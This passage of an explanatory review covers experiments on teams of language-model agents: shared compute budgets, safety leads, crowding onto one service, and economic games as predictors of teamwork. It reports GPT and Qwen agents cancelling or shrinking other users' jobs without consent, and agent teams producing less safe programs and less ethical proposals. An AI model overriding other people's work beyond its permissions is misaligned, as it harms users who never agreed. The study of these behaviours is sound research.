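Agents that work for different people have even less reason to look after the group as a whole. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) gave each user a separate agent and let the agents compete for something they all needed. In the first of four settings, 4 to 16 researchers had computing jobs to run overnight on a shared budget of tokens, the units of text that a model processes. Each agent knew only what its own user had told it, but agents could look at the shared schedule and message one another.

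In one scenario, four users have jobs that need 288 million tokens in total, but the budget is 100 million. Nadia needs 72 million for the evidence behind an important product launch. Viktor needs 54 million for ten experiments, the later of which matter less. Omar's routine checks need 72 million, and Rosa's project, which can wait until Friday, needs 90 million.

All the jobs start automatically. If nobody intervenes, they use 320,000 tokens a minute and exhaust the budget in a little over five hours, but 90 of the 92 jobs take 15 hours. Cancelling Rosa's and Omar's jobs is not enough, because Nadia's and Viktor's jobs still need 126 million tokens, which is more than the budget, and none of them would finish. If Viktor's agent also drops five of his experiments, the remaining jobs fit within the budget.

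If each agent touches only its own user's jobs, these cuts are complements, since each adds much more to the group's result once the others have been made. But the scheduler lets any agent cancel any job, so a single agent willing to cancel other users' jobs could make all the cuts, in which case the agents' efforts are substitutes. Agents running on GPT and Qwen models cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without consent an average of 3.9 to 7.1 times per run. Claude Sonnet 5 rarely did so, and Claude Opus 5 never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it, though the users whose jobs were cancelled may have objected.

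Paliskara and colleagues scored each run by the value of the finished jobs, as a percentage of the highest value possible within the budget. Across all scenarios, teams reached 30 per cent with Opus 5 and 12 per cent with Sonnet 5. A single coordinator serving all the users reached 64 and 32 per cent. When the agents could not message one another, they reached only 7 and 2 per cent.

Agents were more likely to stay idle in larger teams. With Sonnet 5, the share of agents that ever took any action fell from 66 per cent in teams of four to 10 per cent in teams of sixteen. With GPT-5.6-sol, it fell from 82 to 25 per cent. A Sonnet team of sixteen therefore had fewer active members on average (about 1.6) than a team of four (about 2.6).

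Theory predicts such a decline when one contribution is enough and nothing determines who should make it. In the earlier example of an all-or-nothing item that one agent could provide, each agent in a team of two contributes with probability one third. If the gain to each agent stays the same, that probability falls to 13 per cent in a team of four and below 3 per cent in a team of sixteen. But the agents in this experiment may not have been making such calculations. Larger teams also face more jobs and more messages, and Paliskara and colleagues used different scenarios for different team sizes. In their regression, the lower scores of larger teams are associated with low participation, late starts and, above all, tokens used on jobs that were never finished.

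Size alone does not always have this effect. When Yadav and colleagues doubled their teams to 20 agents, o3 and o3-mini completed about the same share of the possible tasks as before. Claude Sonnet 4's share fell from 65 to 51 per cent, and DeepSeek-R1's fell by about half.

### Putting one agent in charge

Srinivasan and colleagues tried several ways to get their coders to look after the whole program, including peer review, in which a reviewer had to approve each module before its author could finish. They tested separate reviewers, coders who reviewed one another, and review by the manager. None of these reliably closed the safety gap, even when the researchers instructed reviewers to consider the safety of the whole system and reject anything that endangered it.

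In another version of the sepsis team, the instructions made every coder personally responsible for the safety of the whole system and told each one to fix any problem it saw in any module. That did not close the gap either. Making one coder the safety lead, with the same power to change any file, worked much better. This result resembles the all-or-nothing case in which one contribution is enough and the principal does best by naming the agent who will make it.

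Even so, a lead was not always enough. On the sepsis task, adding one made Opus 4.1 teams no safer and closed only part of the safety gap between Opus 4.7 teams and single agents. Only the combination of a lead and a safety specification, which the manager wrote before dividing up the work, reliably made teams as safe as single agents. The specification by itself hardly changed how often agents tested the program or found harm. Srinivasan and colleagues infer that it made the coders more cautious within their own modules.

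On the news recommender, the lead alone closed 1.5 points of a 12-point gap, while the lead and specification together closed 8.5. In a third set of tasks, teams wrote consulting proposals for ten clients, whose requests ranged from managing a car plant's waste to evading sanctions. With Opus 4.1, teams wrote less ethical proposals than a single consultant, but teams with an independent ethics lead wrote more ethical ones than the single consultant. Opus 4.7 also showed some gaps, and the other three models showed smaller ones. These comparisons leave out runs that produced no proposal, which were most of the runs in one case, so they may miss agents that refused an unethical request outright.

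The safety gains raised costs, because a sepsis program that catches more cases treats more patients. The basic teams had therefore struck a different balance between safety and cost, rather than simply wasting something that a lead could recover. Srinivasan and colleagues take the single agent's balance as the right one. That is reasonable if the principal has chosen a model for its judgement, but it means the gap is not the same quantity as the lost surplus in the two-agent model.

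The teams with a shared computing budget also did better under a lead. Paliskara and colleagues added a lead agent with no jobs of its own. In some versions only the lead could change the schedule, and in others it could only advise. Every version beat the leaderless team at every team size, by 13 to 57 percentage points. When told to rank jobs strictly by value, the lead even beat the coordinator in groups of four and eight users. The coordinator did not have this instruction, so the result does not show that a team with a lead is better than a single agent.

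In the second setting, whether a team had a lead mattered less than what the lead knew. Four users each wanted a change merged into a shared program before a deadline, but there was too little time to test all four. Teams achieved about 80 per cent of the possible value, and coordinators 92 or 93. In the hardest scenario, adding a lead without guidance lowered the result from 65 to 38 per cent with Opus 5 and from 55 to 44 with Sonnet 5. Telling all the agents the release manager's order of priority raised the Opus teams to 97 per cent without any lead.

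In the same setting, a written charter gave all four agents something close to joint responsibility. They were asked to treat their changes as one release, agree on an order early and give up testing time they could not use. In the hardest scenario, the charter raised the result to 81 per cent with Opus 5, but only to 58 per cent with Sonnet 5. Because the charter combined a common goal with practical advice, the advice may have contributed as much to the improvement as the goal did.

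### Agents that choose alike

A group can also lose output through behaviour that benefits none of its agents. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) had agents send jobs to two computer services and instructed each agent to complete its own job before a deadline. One service, A, had failed and then recovered, but the official status report still listed it as unavailable. The researchers gave the agents a record of a successful request, which showed that A was working again.

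At the last opportunity, nine agents each had one job left. Service A could complete six jobs and service B two, so the group could finish eight. In the main comparison, four of the five models sent all or nearly all of their valid requests to A and completed about six jobs.

Better incentives would not obviously help, because self-interest already favoured B when the other agents chose A. If the other eight all choose A, an agent that joins them succeeds with probability 6/9, whereas one that goes to B is certain to succeed. Ezaki and colleagues calculate that self-interested agents who knew the capacities and chose at random in equilibrium would go to A 81 per cent of the time and complete 7.29 jobs on average. Identical agents choosing independently can average at most 7.40. Individual evaluation would therefore account for a loss of only about 0.1 jobs relative to that benchmark, far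 less than the 1.4 jobs the agents actually lost.

The problem arose because copies of the same model had read the same text and answered it in the same way. Ezaki and colleagues gave each agent a random number with no instruction about how to use it. Groups running on GPT-6.1 Sol completed an average of 5.1 jobs when every agent in a group saw the same number and 7.25 when the numbers differed within each group. Agents chose A almost equally often in the two conditions, but with different numbers they no longer all made the same choice at the same time. Groups running on Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite improved from 5.5 to 7.25, while agents running on Claude Haiku 5.5 continued to send every request to A.

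None of these agents were told to maximise the group's total, so the experiment does not show what effect a collective goal would have had. With only a common goal, nine identical agents would still have to decide which two should go to B.

### Predicting teamwork from games

A developer who wants to know how well a model will work in a team could first have it play some of the games that economists use. In *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows*, Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens (2026) had 41 open-weight models play six of these games, including a minimum-effort game like the one in which the Texas students fell to the lowest level. In that game, the models ended near the best outcome for the group in 64 per cent of cases.

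Kumar and colleagues then organised agents running on the same models into four small teams that analysed a dataset and wrote a scientific report. The teams worked in sequence, each using the previous teams' output, and shared one budget. Models that had made more effort in the minimum-effort game wrote more accurate reports, but these reports were also less complete and scored lower for quality. Effort in the game is therefore not enough to rank the models as team members.

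The most consistent predictor was a team-production game modelled on the O-ring theory. Ten players, in two groups of five, each draw between 0 and 10 units from a common pool to improve the quality of their own work. A group's output is the product of its members' quality levels, scaled by how much remains in the pool. If both groups pass a threshold, every player earns 20 units minus what that player drew. Models that drew more wrote less accurate, less complete and lower-quality reports.

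It is hard to say whether drawing more is selfish. Under the game's rules, both groups succeed if everyone draws 6 units but fail if one player cuts back to 5. Up to 6 units, drawing is a sacrifice that the others depend on, and any units beyond that are wasted. A high average could therefore come from players who make sure the project succeeds or from players who take more than they need.

Kumar and colleagues present their results as associations rather than causes, and they control for several measures of general ability. Their statistical model probably still makes the associations look more certain than they are, because its 3,473 observations come from only 41 language models and it has no term for other traits specific to each one. The games can at least serve as a quick first screen, since a round of all six took a median of 1.5 minutes, compared with 10.4 minutes for a single run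 of the scientific task.

### Incentives, scope or missing information?

The table compares the five studies on the features that matter for the theory. In the table, "complements" refers to the group's result rather than to individual payoffs, because most of the agents had no reward from which to calculate a payoff.

| Study | Was reward individual? | Were efforts complements? | Was there a shared state? | Was joint responsibility tested? |
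|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yadav and colleagues | Revenue was individual, but instructions set a group goal | Yes, a task needed all four pieces | No, help went to particular colleagues | No, all conditions had the group goal |
| Srinivasan and colleagues | No reward; each coder had its own module | Not measured; one agent could test the whole | Yes, the safety of the finished system | Yes, by instruction, with little success |
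| Paliskara and colleagues | No reward; each agent served one user | Not measured; depended on who could cancel jobs | Yes, such as the common budget | Partly, through the charter |
| Kumar and colleagues | Individual in the games, none in the scientific task | Yes in two games; not measured in the scientific task | Yes, the budget and final report | No |
| Ezaki and colleagues | No reward; each agent had its own job | No, agents crowded one another out | Yes, the capacity of the services | No |

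Unlike the simulations with learning agents, none of these five studies trained agents under different reward schemes. Such training is possible for language models. *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (2026) describes a method that rewards agents for turning what each of them knows into a good team decision. But most of the studies varied instructions, roles or the number of agents. They provide fairly strong evidence that teams can neglect work that no member has been assigned, but much weaker evidence that individual evaluation is the reason.

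One rival explanation is that agents do only what their instructions say. Srinivasan and colleagues observe that staying within an assigned task can be sensible, since an agent that freely rewrites other agents' work may do damage. Obedience would explain why a coder who sees a dangerous fault in another module leaves it alone, while a safety lead, whose task covers the whole program, acts on it. But it does not explain why safety stayed low when every coder's assignment included fixing faults anywhere in the program.

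Missing information is another possibility, because dividing a task usually divides the facts too. The third setting in *Worse Together* tests this. Patients' agents try to get urgent appointments at a fully booked clinic, which requires moving someone whose visit is routine. In some scenarios each patient explains the whole problem in one call, and in others the facts arrive over several calls. The table shows the percentage of urgent patients who got an appointment in time without the displaced patient losing theirs.

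| Model | Facts together: team | Facts together: coordinator | Facts scattered: team | Facts scattered: coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | 93 | 97 | 57 | 93 |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 90 | 90 | 45 | 70 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 85 | 89 | 45 | 60 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 71 | 83 | 70 | 85 |
| Qwen3.8-max | 83 | 92 | 68 | 76 |

For the first three models, most of the gap between team and coordinator disappears when the facts arrive together, but for Opus 5 and Qwen3.8-max it hardly changes. When Opus 5 failed a patient whose facts were scattered, the agent handling the case had every relevant fact 57 per cent of the time. It usually offered an appointment on a later day instead of moving a routine one. Instructions that included a rule against such alternatives raised the Opus team's success over all scenarios from 71 to 95 per cent, above the coordinator's 84. Unclear instructions about what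 the clinic wanted had hindered the agents more than missing facts had.

Poor coordination explains much of the teams' weaker performance in the fourth setting, in which personal assistants placed a group order or made a booking. One user had a particular request, such as ordering only a side dish, and the coordinator honoured it about twice as often as the teams did. The request nearly always reached the agent that placed the order, but in a third to a half of runs that agent placed the order before reading the message. Paliskara and colleagues reran failed cases with a rule that blocked the order until the agent had read its messages. With Opus 5, 73 per cent of these cases succeeded, compared with 46 per cent when rerun without the rule. Letting only a lead place the order made almost no difference.

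A researcher could isolate the effect of evaluation by giving all eight coders in each sepsis team the full task and permission to change any file. The researcher would tell half the teams that the principal scores each coder on its own module, and the other half that the principal scores everyone on the finished program. None of the five studies made this comparison.

The sharing bonus in Yadav and colleagues' experiment comes closest, because it changed what an agent earned for helping while leaving its information and tasks the same. The large response from o3 is the best evidence in these studies that a reward for shared effort can change how a language-model agent behaves. But an agent that reads that it will earn $1,000 for every piece it sends also learns that its principal wants it to send them, just as Brandts and Cooper's employees may have taken a higher bonus as a sign of what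 to expect from one another. For most of the models, telling the agents to send the pieces worked better than the bonus.
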